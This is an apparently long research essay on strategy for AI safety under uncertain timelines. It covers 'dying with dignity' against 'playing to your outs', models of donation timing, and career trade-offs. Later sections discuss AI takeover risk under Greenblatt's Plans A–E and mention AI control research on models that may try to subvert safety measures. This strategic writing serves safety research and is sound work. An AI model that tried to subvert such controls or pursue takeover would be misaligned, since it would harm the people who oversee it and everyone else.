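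He also thought they overestimated their plans. Even a plan that seemed to him certain to work might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seemed to have a 40% chance would have none. He compared alignment to rocketry, where a mistake in the theory usually makes the rocket explode sooner and rarely makes it fly better than expected. He gave no data for the percentages, and taken literally they would rule out nearly every safety project. His claim that people overestimate their plans is more credible than his percentages, because people who need a plan to work are likely to overlook its problems.

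Yudkowsky expected any surviving world to contain a pleasant surprise that nobody had predicted, and people with the resources and clear judgement to take advantage of it. They would have these, he thought, because they had kept trying to understand their real situation. A participant in the discussion summarised his advice, apparently to his satisfaction, as being to look for ideas that could work in many different scenarios or, failing that, ideas that need only one fairly likely miracle.

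*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* explains why Yudkowsky proposed a new goal instead of a more hopeful belief. Someone who thinks survival is out of reach could come to believe that a plan will save everyone, or could aim to improve the log-odds of survival, which is possible even when the odds are terrible. Either change could lead to worse decisions, but Yudkowsky thinks a new goal does less damage because a false belief can spread into other beliefs. Log-odds are still a poor guide to choosing between worlds.

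*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* argues more broadly against comforting beliefs. It holds that humanity is in danger because too many people believe what is pleasant or convenient, and for that reason it rejects finding hope in implausible plans. This is persuasive as a warning about company executives and politicians, but it is less clear that one researcher's private optimism about a project does similar harm, as long as they would notice if it failed.

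### Playing to your outs

Yudkowsky called his new goal dying "with dignity". In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted the strategy for the sake of argument but thought the name would discourage people. It reminded him of terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. He proposed "play to your outs" instead, a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering* that Eli Rose had suggested to him.

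An *out* is a possible development that would still let a losing player win, such as drawing a particular card. Limiting the damage each turn usually won't save a player who is far behind, so it is better to work out which draws could still win the game and play as if one of them is coming, even if it probably isn't.

A card player who plays to an out is conditioning on drawing it, but Ladish said he was not recommending that anyone assume an unlikely scheme would work. People have to find a real out before they can play to it, and he expected that they might spend most of their time looking, for example for promising alignment strategies, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would slow the race between developers.

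Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he also thought it reasonable to start work on one of them even if the others seem unlikely to come together. He distinguished assuming these necessary steps from assuming "comfortable improbabilities", which people accept because the alternative is unpleasant.

The distinction is sound because a necessary condition for survival is true in every world where humanity survives. If survival requires a treaty, a planner who assumes there will be one discards no chance of survival. If humanity could also survive without a treaty because alignment turns out to be easy, the same assumption discards the worlds where humanity survives that way. So before making an assumption, a planner can ask whether humanity could survive if it were false.

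Even when a plan has to assume that some condition will hold, an estimate of the work's value should include the probability of that condition. Suppose survival requires four independent conditions, each with a 30% chance, so that the chance of all four is 0.81%. A researcher who raises one of them from 30% to 40% raises the total to 1.08%, a gain of 0.27 percentage points. Assuming that the other three will hold would make the gain look like ten points. That error does not affect the choice between two ways of meeting the same condition, but it would badly distort a comparison with work that does not depend on the other three.

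### Outs that nobody has noticed

In the discussion of *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one reader objected that people working on AI risk, unlike card players, don't know what is in the deck. They may be wrong that something is an out, and they may know only a small proportion of the outs that exist, so playing to one could ruin another they never noticed. Another reader added that a losing player's best hope may be that the next few turns go less badly than expected, in which case ordinary good play is better than a gamble on one card.

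Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard, but thought people who aim for dignity have the same problem, since nobody is likely to win without some idea of how. He said he didn't know of any outs himself. He was working on things an out might require and hoping someone would find one.

In practice, this is close to what one defender of Yudkowsky's phrase recommended. The defender compared the most promising plans to tidying a program's code when nobody knows where the bugs are. Such work would be useful whichever route to success appeared.

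Planners who assume a winnable world can also misjudge which worlds are winnable and never find out. In an example from the May 2023 post, someone has spent most of their effort on a tractable world with a 5% probability. If a world with a 10% probability that had looked hopeless then becomes just as tractable, it is worth twice as much, and they might drop everything to work on it. But they would notice the change only if somebody had kept studying that world.

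The pessimist gives the short, hard world a 1% chance of success, and it receives only 4% of the impact weight. If its real chance of success is 10%, that share rises to 27%. Even a 20% chance that the pessimist has made this mistake raises the share to about 10%. This justifies some research into worlds that seem hopeless, if the research takes few resources, but it doesn't justify giving those worlds an equal share of the effort.

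### Desperate plans

People who believe that only one plan can save humanity may accept a lot of damage to carry it out. Suppose a drastic plan depends on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being true. If the assumption is true, the plan raises the chance of survival from 1% to 5%. If it is false, the plan lowers the chance from 10% to 8%. Someone who takes the assumption for granted sees a fivefold improvement, but the plan lowers the overall chance of survival by 1.4 percentage points. The plan would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of survival by less than about 0.44 points when the assumption was false.

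In the 2017 dialogue, for example, Amber thinks of persuading investors to fund a safer rival to Mr. Topaz's company. Coral agrees that a company run by someone with a real talent for security might help, but expects the investors to choose another Topaz. The rival would make it harder for any careful company to reach the market first. Topaz might also rush his own product, making it even less likely to be secure. Amber's plan would help in the unlikely scenario where investors choose well and do harm in the others.

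Ladish's essay briefly answers the worry that the phrase "playing to your outs" encourages drastic or violent acts. He wrote that most such plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and that the phrase gives nobody permission to carry out bad plans. Several readers did not find this reassuring. One pointed out that it is much easier to do enormous damage than to solve alignment, so the phrase could do harm overall even if it inspired many good plans and only a few reckless ones. The reader thought buying time was an obvious temptation, because it is easy to think of bad ways to do it. People could act on such a plan without consciously deciding that there was no other hope, simply because they forgot to ask whether there was any.

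Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but said that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. He mentioned Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. That attack fell far short of the cult's aims but still killed people, so the example is not very comforting. Competent people also make mistakes that do serious harm without violence, such as discrediting a cause or starting a race.

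His stronger reply was about motivation. He thought too few people were trying to devise good plans, and that this was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt their motivation, though Ladish did not know how common this was. He was very confident that the language of dignity was bad for him, but not that his own phrase would suit most people.

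Another reader worried about coordination. If a hundred people without shared leadership each assume a different winnable scenario, many of their plans will conflict. For example, one person may want developers to share safety methods widely while another wants the same methods kept secret. People who weight scenarios by impact can disagree too, but each has a reason to care about damage to the other's plan, because they still give some weight to the worlds where that plan works.

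### What it costs to keep playing

Someone who thinks only about how to win can also forget what they give up by continuing to try. The May 2023 post describes a card player who values winning at $100 and the benefits of resigning early, such as time for something more enjoyable, at $1. The player should resign once the chance of winning drops below 1%. A player who assumes the winning card is coming will never notice that drop.

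Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to himself. He wrote in 2022 that he had worked hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, and had burned himself out to some extent. He did not regret it, because he thought effort mattered most at those odds. Once he believed the chance was close to zero, he took some time off and tried a little less hard.

The card player's rule does not apply directly to people working on AI risk. A player who resigns gives up the whole remaining chance of winning, whereas a researcher who stops gives up only what their own work would have added. If humanity has a 1% chance of survival and the researcher's work adds a millionth of a percentage point, the researcher should weigh the value of that increase against what they would sacrifice to continue. The value of the future may be large enough to justify the work, but the researcher can judge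 this only by taking into account how small the increase is.

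## When to do the work and spend the money

In the four-world table, long-timeline worlds had three times as much work as short-timeline ones. Future workers will do much of that work, and they can help only if AI has not already arrived. People working now can also prepare for late AI, but they are the only ones who can prepare for early AI.

### Five hundred people and two dates

The 2023 contributor imagined a planner who directs all 500 of the world's AI safety workers. In this scenario, AI will arrive in either 10 or 20 years, with equal odds. If it has not arrived after 10 years, only the 20-year case remains, so all 500 will spend the second decade on it.

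Splitting 500 people evenly between the early and late cases during the first decade gives the late case three times as much work in total. The early case gets 2,500 person-years, while the late case gets 2,500 in the first decade and another 5,000 in the second, when everyone works on it. To give the two cases equal totals, all 500 people would have to spend the first decade on early AI.

The same reasoning works for other odds and dates. Count all the work people will do before the early date as one unit, and let *s* be the share of it that goes to early AI. Let *g* be the amount of work people will do between the two dates, in the same units, and *p* the probability that AI comes early. The early case then receives *s* and the late case receives 1 − *s* + *g*. Under logarithmic returns, with difficulty equally uncertain in both cases, the planner maximises:

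*p* ln(*s*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s* + *g*)

At the maximum, moving a little work from one case to the other makes no difference:

*p*/*s* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *s* + *g*)

Solving for *s* gives:

*s* = (1 + *g*) × *p*, up to a maximum of 100%

This split makes each case's share of all work, present and future, equal to its probability. Present work has to lean towards early AI because all future work will go to late AI.

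| Later work relative to present work (*g*) | Early AI 10% likely | 25% likely | 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 38% | 75% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row fits a constant workforce and AI arriving in 10 or 15 years. The last row roughly fits a workforce that grows by 25% a year for two decades.

Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years. If it would otherwise happen in ten years, *g* is 3 even without growth, and everyone should work on the early case. Ord gives a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. If it would otherwise arrive in 20 years, *g* is again 3, and 80% of people should work on the early case. In this simple model, Ord and Greenblatt should give similar advice about present work, even though they disagree a great deal about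 dates.

### Work that carries over and work that has to start now

The formula assumes that work on early AI is useless if AI comes late, and vice versa. If half of the work on early AI would also help with late AI, moving a person to the early problem takes only half as much away from the late one, so the best share of people to put on early AI doubles. A planner who gives early AI a 25% chance, with *g* equal to 1, should then put everyone on it instead of half. If instead a fifth of the work on late AI also helps with early AI, and nothing carries over the other way, the same planner's best share falls from 50% to 31%.

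The amount of work already done also matters. If past work equals half a unit and helps equally in both cases, the same planner's share falls from 50% to 25%. The early problem is then less neglected than the formula implies.

The other main assumption is that work on late AI can wait, but some of it can't, because it has to happen in sequence or because it recruits the people who will do the later work. If a year of work on the late problem is worth five times as much now as after the early date, the best share of present work for early AI falls from 50% to 30%. If later workers could contribute nothing, the best split would match the probabilities, with 25% for early AI and 75% for late.

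Sometimes an effort fails unless a small group starts well in advance. In the example with 500 people and even odds, the formula assigns everyone to early AI. Suppose one long project for the late case needs 100 of them now. If the difficulty of the early problem spans four orders of magnitude, moving them lowers the chance of success in the early case by about 2.4 percentage points. The planner should assign them to the project if it adds more than 2.4 points to the chance of success in the late case. That is not a high threshold for a project that nobody can start later.

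A planner who repeats the calculation every year could put off long projects indefinitely, because there will always be a nearer date to prepare for. A ten-year project may look like a poor choice in 2026, 2029 and 2032, and if AI arrives in 2042, nobody will have begun it.

### Keeping options open

Preparing for the early date also leaves more room to correct a mistake. Someone who prepares for 2033 and finds that AI is coming in 2043 has ten years to change plans, but someone who prepares for 2043 and sees it arrive in 2033 has none. The 2023 contributor compared this to a student who gets a deadline wrong and usually loses less by finishing too early than by missing it. Planners will also learn more about the date as new models appear and governments respond.

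A planner should not add a bonus for this option value, because the formula already assumes that everyone will switch to the late case after the early date passes. But the formula leaves out what people will have learned by then. If better knowledge makes each later year of work twice as useful, *g* doubles, and the planner with a 25% chance of early AI should put 75% of present effort into the early case instead of 50%.

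The option to switch is valuable only if people still have the resources to use it. Researchers who exhaust themselves preparing for 2028 may do little in the 2030s. The contributor accepted that focusing too much on early AI could leave people regretting that they never began slow projects.

Unlike working hours, money can be saved for next year, by which time it will probably have grown. Saving also lets donors delay choosing what to fund. They therefore have to decide when to spend as well as what to fund.

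### The 2022 spending model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice in detail. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) In the model, a hypothetical funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk and decides each year how much to save and how much to spend on research and influence. *Research* includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. *Influence* is anything that affects how developers build AI, from personal connections to laws.

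Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises:

∫ *p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*) × e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*, and *Q*(*t*) is the chance of success if it does. The last factor discounts by about 2% a year for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

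The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and later by 8.5%. Doubling a year's spending on research produces 23% more of it, and doubling the spending on influence produces 15% more. Influence loses half its value in under three years, and buying it eventually costs 50 times as much as in 2015. Cook estimated about 40 inputs in all, and reported spending at least five minutes on each and "sometimes no more".

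The table shows the best average share of capital to spend each year until 2030. The figure in brackets is the improvement in the chance of success, after the discount, compared with always spending 4% a year.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25% chance of success if AGI had come in 2022) | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium (10%) | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
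| Hard (4%) | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, when they were spending at most 3%. The best schedule usually gave a 5–15% better chance of success than spending only the returns on the capital. These improvements are relative, so a 15% gain would raise a 40% chance of success to 46%.

Alignment difficulty has opposite effects at the two ends of the table because the curve is S-shaped. If alignment is hard and AGI is close, the funder has to spend quickly to have any hope of reaching the steep part of the curve. If alignment is hard and AGI is decades away, it is better to let the money grow until there is enough to reach that part. When AGI would probably come early, saving for late AGI was the better strategy in the model only in unusual cases, such as when the initial chance of success was tiny but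 the funder could reach a steep rise after a few decades.

A second model covers people, skills and trust, which grow by 40% a year at first and which the funder can use up to produce work that helps immediately. The best rate of using them up was only 5–10% a year with a 2030 median, and about 3% at most with later medians. A safety community could therefore spend its money fast while putting most of its people's time into training and recruitment.

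The exact percentages are not very reliable. The essay's text gives a gain of around 30% for medium difficulty and a 2040 median, twice the figure in its table. When Cook later allowed for uncertainty in nearly all the inputs, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. One reader, after only a quick skim, thought the model contained mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. The same reader pointed out that a donor who controls only part of the money also has to consider how other donors will respond, which makes this a problem in game theory.

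Cook and Corlouer thought the biggest weakness of their analysis, especially if AGI arrives late, was that it left out other people's research. If academics or companies will do most of the work anyway, the funder's timing hardly matters.

The $4 billion estimate was out of date within weeks, because more than half of the wealth behind it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. The model's sensitivity test shows how much a loss of this kind could matter. Halving the starting money lowered the discounted chance of success by 31%, while multiplying it by ten roughly doubled that chance.

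### How much a better forecast is worth

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, published two months later, Cook (2022) used the same model to estimate the value of an accurate forecast. If a funder who was nearly certain of a forecast with a median of 2039 became nearly certain of one with a median of 2027, switching to the best schedule for the new forecast would improve the discounted chance of success by 40%. If the median moved from 2027 to 2039 instead, switching to the slower schedule would improve it by 20%.

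These gains go to people who were almost sure of the wrong date. Cook found that changing the probability of short timelines by less than ten percentage points was worth little or nothing. A funder who already gives the two forecasts equal probability has a schedule that works fairly well under both. By this estimate, METR's report of faster progress at Anthropic was most valuable to donors who had been confident that AI was far away, and should have changed much less for those already spending as if AI might come in 2027.

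### Is money useful after AI arrives?

An earlier model, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021), gave much lower spending rates. It also had a single fund paying for safety research, but the fund could change its spending only once a decade. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best rate peaked at about 3% a year. With a median ten years away, it was 5% for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI had not arrived. With a median a century away, the best plan was to spend nothing for 50 years.

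The low spending rates in Dickens's model come largely from the fund's objective. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about the chance of success, so money left over when AGI arrives has no value. Dickens's fund is worth nothing if humanity dies out, and otherwise its value is the logarithm of the money that remains. In an earlier draft of Dickens's model, leftover money had no value, and the fund spent a much larger share each decade and, under some conditions, everything at once. Dickens changed this because it seemed too obvious that the fund should spend heavily on AI safety if the money had no other use.

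A reader objected that if friendly AI secures an enormous future, a charity's bank balance when the AI arrives is trivial. Dickens replied that the final version was not necessarily more accurate than the draft.

The objection looks stronger once the logarithm is worked out. Suppose a fund has $4 billion and could spend half of it to raise the chance of survival from 50% to 54%. If the formula uses millions of dollars, saving has a value of 0.5 × ln(4,000) = 4.15 and spending has a value of 0.54 × ln(2,000) = 4.10, so the fund should save. If it uses dollars, the values are 11.1 and 11.6, so the fund should spend. The unit matters because the formula treats surviving with one unit of money as no better than extinction. The formula is therefore not a good enough reason for a donor to keep $2 billion and give up a four-point improvement in humanity's chance of survival.

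*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) models one person's donations. It no longer gives leftover money any value, because it assumes that money stops mattering after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything. If the date were known, the donor would give the same amount every year until then. If the singularity were equally likely to be five or ten years away, the donor would spread half the money over five years and half over ten, giving 15% of the starting amount in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. With a full probability distribution over possible dates and a median of seven years, donations start at about 20% a year.

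That is at least four times the highest rate from 2021, partly because the timeline is shorter and partly because Dickens put no value on money after AI arrives. Dickens also left out investment returns. One reader thought that funds specialising in AI might make 50–100% a year, which would be a good reason to wait. Dickens answered that a few years of very high returns are poor evidence that they will continue, because other investors have seen them too and prices have already adjusted.

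In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast with Tom Davidson, William MacAskill argues that philanthropists should spend some money now but save most of it for the rapid progress that follows the automation of AI research. Investments might grow 10 to 100 times by then. Donors could also pay for AI labour instead of hiring scarce people, so organisations would no longer have to grow slowly. Some opportunities might be extremely cheap for donors who adapt faster than governments and large institutions.

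Cook had guessed nearly the opposite about the last months before AGI. Only a few researchers inside the leading company would have the access they needed, so doubling research spending would produce less than 4% more research. On Cook's guess, saved money is nearly useless for alignment in that period, whereas on MacAskill's it buys more than ever. Which of them is right depends on whether outside donors will be able to buy AI labour that is both capable and trustworthy before the important decisions have been made. If alignment is hard, the labour may be capable long before anyone can trust it with alignment research.

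In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away 5% of their budget by the end of 2029. Carol N recommends 30–50%, partly because organisations need years to learn how to use large sums. MacAskill shares some of this worry and acknowledges that his argument might fail if good philanthropy depends on real-world experience that AI cannot speed up. A reader in the discussion quotes Mowshowitz, who thinks donors who expect an intelligence explosion should spend as fast as possible. He argues that by the time their investments pay off, humanity will either have lost or have plenty of money for safety.

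Carol N traces much of the disagreement to values. MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are, and he gave a world that avoids takeover only about a 4–7% chance of reaching a near-best future. Someone with that view has more reason to save money for the period when people decide what to do with advanced AI. The argument for saving is therefore much stronger for trajectory impact than for preventing a takeover.

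### New money from AI companies

Saving to invest in AI makes less sense when other donors already own stakes in AI companies. Carol N imagines a donor who could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the investment has grown tenfold, the fortunes of donors at Anthropic and OpenAI will have grown tenfold too. The $10 billion might then be 1% of a $1 trillion annual total. If returns are logarithmic, a donation's impact depends on its share of total funding, so the $10 billion would do far less good than $1 billion would have done this year.

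The new fortunes now exist, but most of the money has not reached charities. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at November's IPO price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

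*The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic wealth could add $37 billion a year to charitable giving if donors aim to spend 10% annually. If the companies' valuations doubled and donors aimed for 15%, the figure would be closer to $100 billion. Both figures are targets, and actual donations could be much lower.

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, but even a small fraction would greatly increase the field's funding. Two per cent of the $37 billion would be $740 million, while Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) put safety spending at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some donors will need help choosing what to fund. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, now runs an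 AI safety fund that other donors can join.

Both the wealth and the forecasts support spending faster than the 2022 model's recommendations, because shorter timelines and a richer funder each raise the best rate of spending in that model. Its most urgent case gave AGI a 25% chance within about five years and a 50% chance within eight. Greenblatt gives automated AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Cook has also guessed that money will most likely be useless after superintelligence, and thinks this supports donating more aggressively.

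The timing of the new money matters as much as the amount. If Lifland and colleagues are right that superhuman AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, employees won't be able to sell most of their shares until a few months before then. A donor featured on the EA Forum Podcast (2026) gives this urgency as the main reason for donating a larger share of their income now, and adds that early donations can build organisations able to use the later money.

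Suppose a group of charities will receive $1 million this year and $10 million next year. Under logarithmic returns, an extra dollar does ten times as much good this year as next year, so it would be worth giving now even if rushing meant wasting 80% of it. But the new money might not come, because company valuations could collapse or donors could lose interest once they are rich. People left jobs to start safety organisations when FTX was giving money away, and lost their funding a few months later. If there is an even chance that next year's total stays at $1 million, a dollar given this year is worth only about 1.8 times as much as one given next year, and waiting would be better if rushing meant wasting more than 45% of it.

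## Dividing the work among people, funders and plans

People can't save working hours as they save money, but they can invest them by training now in order to achieve more later.

### Is a master's degree worth two years?

tlevin, who proposed measuring decision importance, works through an example. Someone could take an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or spend two years on a master's degree first. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference.

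Suppose someone is choosing between starting work now and first spending two years on a degree that would make their later work 40% more effective. If they plan around only a median date for transformative AI, say the end of 2033, the two options tie exactly, because seven years of ordinary work are worth the same as five years of the more effective work. Using a full probability distribution over arrival dates, tlevin finds that getting the degree is slightly better.

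tlevin then replaces the arrival date with the spread of important decisions, using rough shares that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. Greenblatt puts only 15% of decision importance before 2029, less than his 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028, because many important decisions will come after automation. Finally, tlevin multiplies each share by the leverage of work in that period and scales the results to add up to 100%.

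| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The student and the person who starts work immediately would score the same after 2036, so these totals cover only the years before then. On decision importance alone, the person who starts immediately scores 60 (15 + 25 + 20). The student scores nothing before 2029 and 63 (1.4 × 45) afterwards, so the degree is the better choice. With the adjusted shares, the person who starts immediately scores 87 and the student 61.

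tlevin adapted the leverage figures from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, and warns that they may be totally wrong. But they would have to be far off to change the answer here. The degree loses 15 points times the early multiplier and gains 18 points (40% of 45), so it is the better choice only if work before 2029 has less than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. If the benefit lasted beyond 2036, the threshold would rise to about 1.6. With the multiplier at 3, the degree would have to double the student's later effectiveness to break even.

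The multiplier is high partly because few people are working on the problem now, so it will fall if many people act on it. Under logarithmic returns, a multiplier of 3 would fall to 1.2 if early work grew to two and a half times its current amount, and the next person would then do equally well to take the degree. The adjusted shares therefore show where one more person's work counts for most, but they are a poor guide to how the whole field should divide its effort.

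### Same forecast, different careers

tlevin also assumes that, without the degree, the person would be as effective in 2027 as in 2035. That may be true of someone in mid-career, but it is unlikely for a 22-year-old. A graduate who would be less than 40% as effective before 2029 as afterwards should take the degree even with the multiplier at 3, because the two lost years then cost fewer than 18 points. Two people can agree on every number in the table and rightly make opposite choices.

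Delaney advises a specialist at an AI company to concentrate on very short timelines and a student to concentrate on longer ones, because together they get more done this way than if each worked on both. Suppose that in a year the specialist could do ten units of useful work on early AI or five on late AI, while the student could do one unit on early AI or six on late AI. If each divides the year equally, they produce 5.5 units for early AI and 5.5 for late AI. If each specialises, they produce ten units for early AI and six for late AI.

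The field as a whole still needs to hedge across scenarios, but one person has less reason to, because their work is too small to crowd any one problem. A large funder can crowd a neglected area with its grants, so it has a reason to support work suited to several timelines even if it thinks one of them matters most.

Skills and contacts matter as much as age. An experienced official who can draft a law this winter has little reason to write a book about the 2040s instead. Someone with a rare chance to found a research institute may have little to offer before 2029 anyway, and so give up little by taking it.

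### Ord's case for a portfolio

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin (2026) asked Ord about advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. Ord agrees that work aimed at early AI is more neglected and more concrete, and that it prepares for the period when society is least ready. He thinks governments still do far too little of it. But he rejects the advice as a rule for everyone. The risk that AI arrives before a five-year project is finished might cut the project's expected value by a fifth or even half, but it would still be the better choice if it would otherwise do ten or a hundred times as much good as a shorter one.

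Ord's reply holds even with tlevin's weights. A project that achieves nothing before 2029 keeps 56% of the total weight, so once it starts to work, it must be at least 1.8 times as effective as a project that is useful in every period. A project that achieves nothing until after 2036 keeps only 13% and must be almost eight times as effective. The master's degree fails this test because a 40% improvement is too small, but a new treaty or field of research might pass.

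The weak point is the factor of ten or a hundred, which has to be an average that includes failures. Ord's examples, such as Giving What We Can and the field of AI governance, are projects that worked, but most attempts to found a movement or a field do not. If one attempt in twenty succeeds and the rest achieve nothing, a success has to be worth 200 ordinary projects for the average to be ten.

Ord also thinks that fear of regret distorts these choices. People avoid long projects because they imagine feeling like a "chump" if AI makes years of their work obsolete. But they could feel that way and still have made the right decision on the evidence available.

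Ord proposes that the safety community and governments make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeframe. He compares them to a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others think could take ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, and different residents can do each job. The value of some AI projects also depends heavily on when advanced AI arrives. Ord sees no point in building a European alternative to American AI if advanced AI is two years away, but thinks it could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away.

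*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) applies similar reasoning to investors and considers diversity across the whole investment system more important than hedging by each investor. It also recommends that governments invest in things that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination. Under tlevin's weights, a project that helps only before 2029 has to be about 2.3 times as effective in that period to beat one that is useful in every period.

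### How the field divides its work now

It is hard to balance effort across scenarios without knowing how that effort is divided now. Ord suspects, but is not sure, that the field is betting on early AI, and tlevin thinks the field's current division may not be far from the adjusted shares in the table.

One reader of *Broad Timelines* disagreed with Ord and thought the field hedges too little against early AI. The reader complained that people researching problems other than alignment almost never ask how anyone would solve those problems if timelines are short. They also wanted less work on alignment and more on lengthening timelines.

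Nobody appears to have published figures on how AI safety work is divided across timeline scenarios. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people do technical work and 500 do policy, advocacy and similar work, and it breaks down the technical staff by research area. These categories show little about which timelines people are planning for, since a policy adviser may be working on a bill for next spring or a treaty for 2040.

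A newer census may help with the totals. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes a spring 2026 project for MATS, which trains safety researchers. A researcher tried to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its headcount and annual spending, and expected MATS to publish the results later in the year. The results will describe the field just before an expected large increase in funding.

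Information about alignment difficulty is slightly better. One public catalogue of technical research labels each research programme as meant for average or worst-case conditions. It classes AI control, which tries to get useful work from models that may be trying to subvert safety measures, as worst-case research. But it puts the number of people working on control at between 5 and 50, and ranges that wide can't show how the field divides its effort. A census could give a much clearer picture if each organisation reported when it expects its main projects to produce useful results, and whether they would still help if alignment turned out to be hard.

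### Plans sorted by political will

People can also divide their work according to how much governments and companies will sacrifice for safety. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, described five levels of this political will and a plan suited to each:

- In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff.
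- In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work.
- In Plan C, the leading AI company has a lead of two to nine months and spends it on preventing misalignment.
- In Plan D, the company's leaders care little, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power.
- In Plan E, almost nobody at the company is trying.

Greenblatt put takeover risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. After weighing the risk under each plan against how likely that plan was, he concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D. He emphasised the staff and leaders of AI companies, who would have to carry these plans out. For Plan E, he recommended building political will.

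The S-shaped curve helps explain this choice. In 2026, Greenblatt put takeover risk at about 20% under Plan C and 45% under Plan D. With those figures, a unit of technical work changes the outcome about 2.5 times as much under Plan C as under Plan A, and 3.8 times as much under Plan D. The multiple for Plan E is also high, at almost three. But a safety method has no effect at a company that won't use it, so the first job under Plan E is to get someone at the company to care about safety.

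### The odds in 2026

Greenblatt also co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* with five others. Published in July, it describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and it recommends a version of Plan A. A supplement by Eli Lifland, another co-author, compares the alternatives. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's median estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover if each plan starts in early 2029. It also reports the range of odds that five of the six co-authors gave for each plan happening. Plan B now means sabotaging China's AI programme to gain time, and a new Plan C+ covers domestic regulation.

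The last column below is a new calculation. It multiplies the midpoint of each range by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of avoiding takeover.

| Plan | Odds of happening | Chance of avoiding takeover | Share of impact weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 9% |
| B: sabotage China, spend the lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% | 15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 21% |
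| C: leading company spends some of its lead | 10–20% | 40% | 19% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 36% |

Plans C+, C and D together account for about 76% of the weight, which supports Greenblatt's earlier advice. They also account for 77% of the probability, so the curve barely affects this result. The advice follows mainly from the authors' belief that governments will probably do little. All five authors thought Plan D was the most likely path.

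The curve matters more in choosing between Plans C and D, because Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagree so much about the danger. Greenblatt puts the chance of avoiding takeover at about 80% under Plan C and 55% under Plan D, while Kokotajlo puts it at about 30% under Plan C and 10% under Plan D. On Greenblatt's figures, a unit of work changes that chance 1.5 times as much under Plan D as under Plan C. On Kokotajlo's, the same work has 2.3 times as much effect under Plan C as under Plan D. This matches Shlegeris's rule that optimists should prepare for the worse case (here Plan D) and pessimists for the better one (Plan C).

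Neglectedness is a much stronger argument against doing technical research for Plan A today, because there will be plenty of people to do that research if governments agree to a long slowdown. In Lifland's comparison, Plan A gets a million researcher-years of safety work and Plan D gets only 200. Even if the field does another 5,000 researcher-years beforehand in both cases, an extra year of research is about 190 times as large a share of the total under Plan D as under Plan A.

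### Working within a plan or changing it

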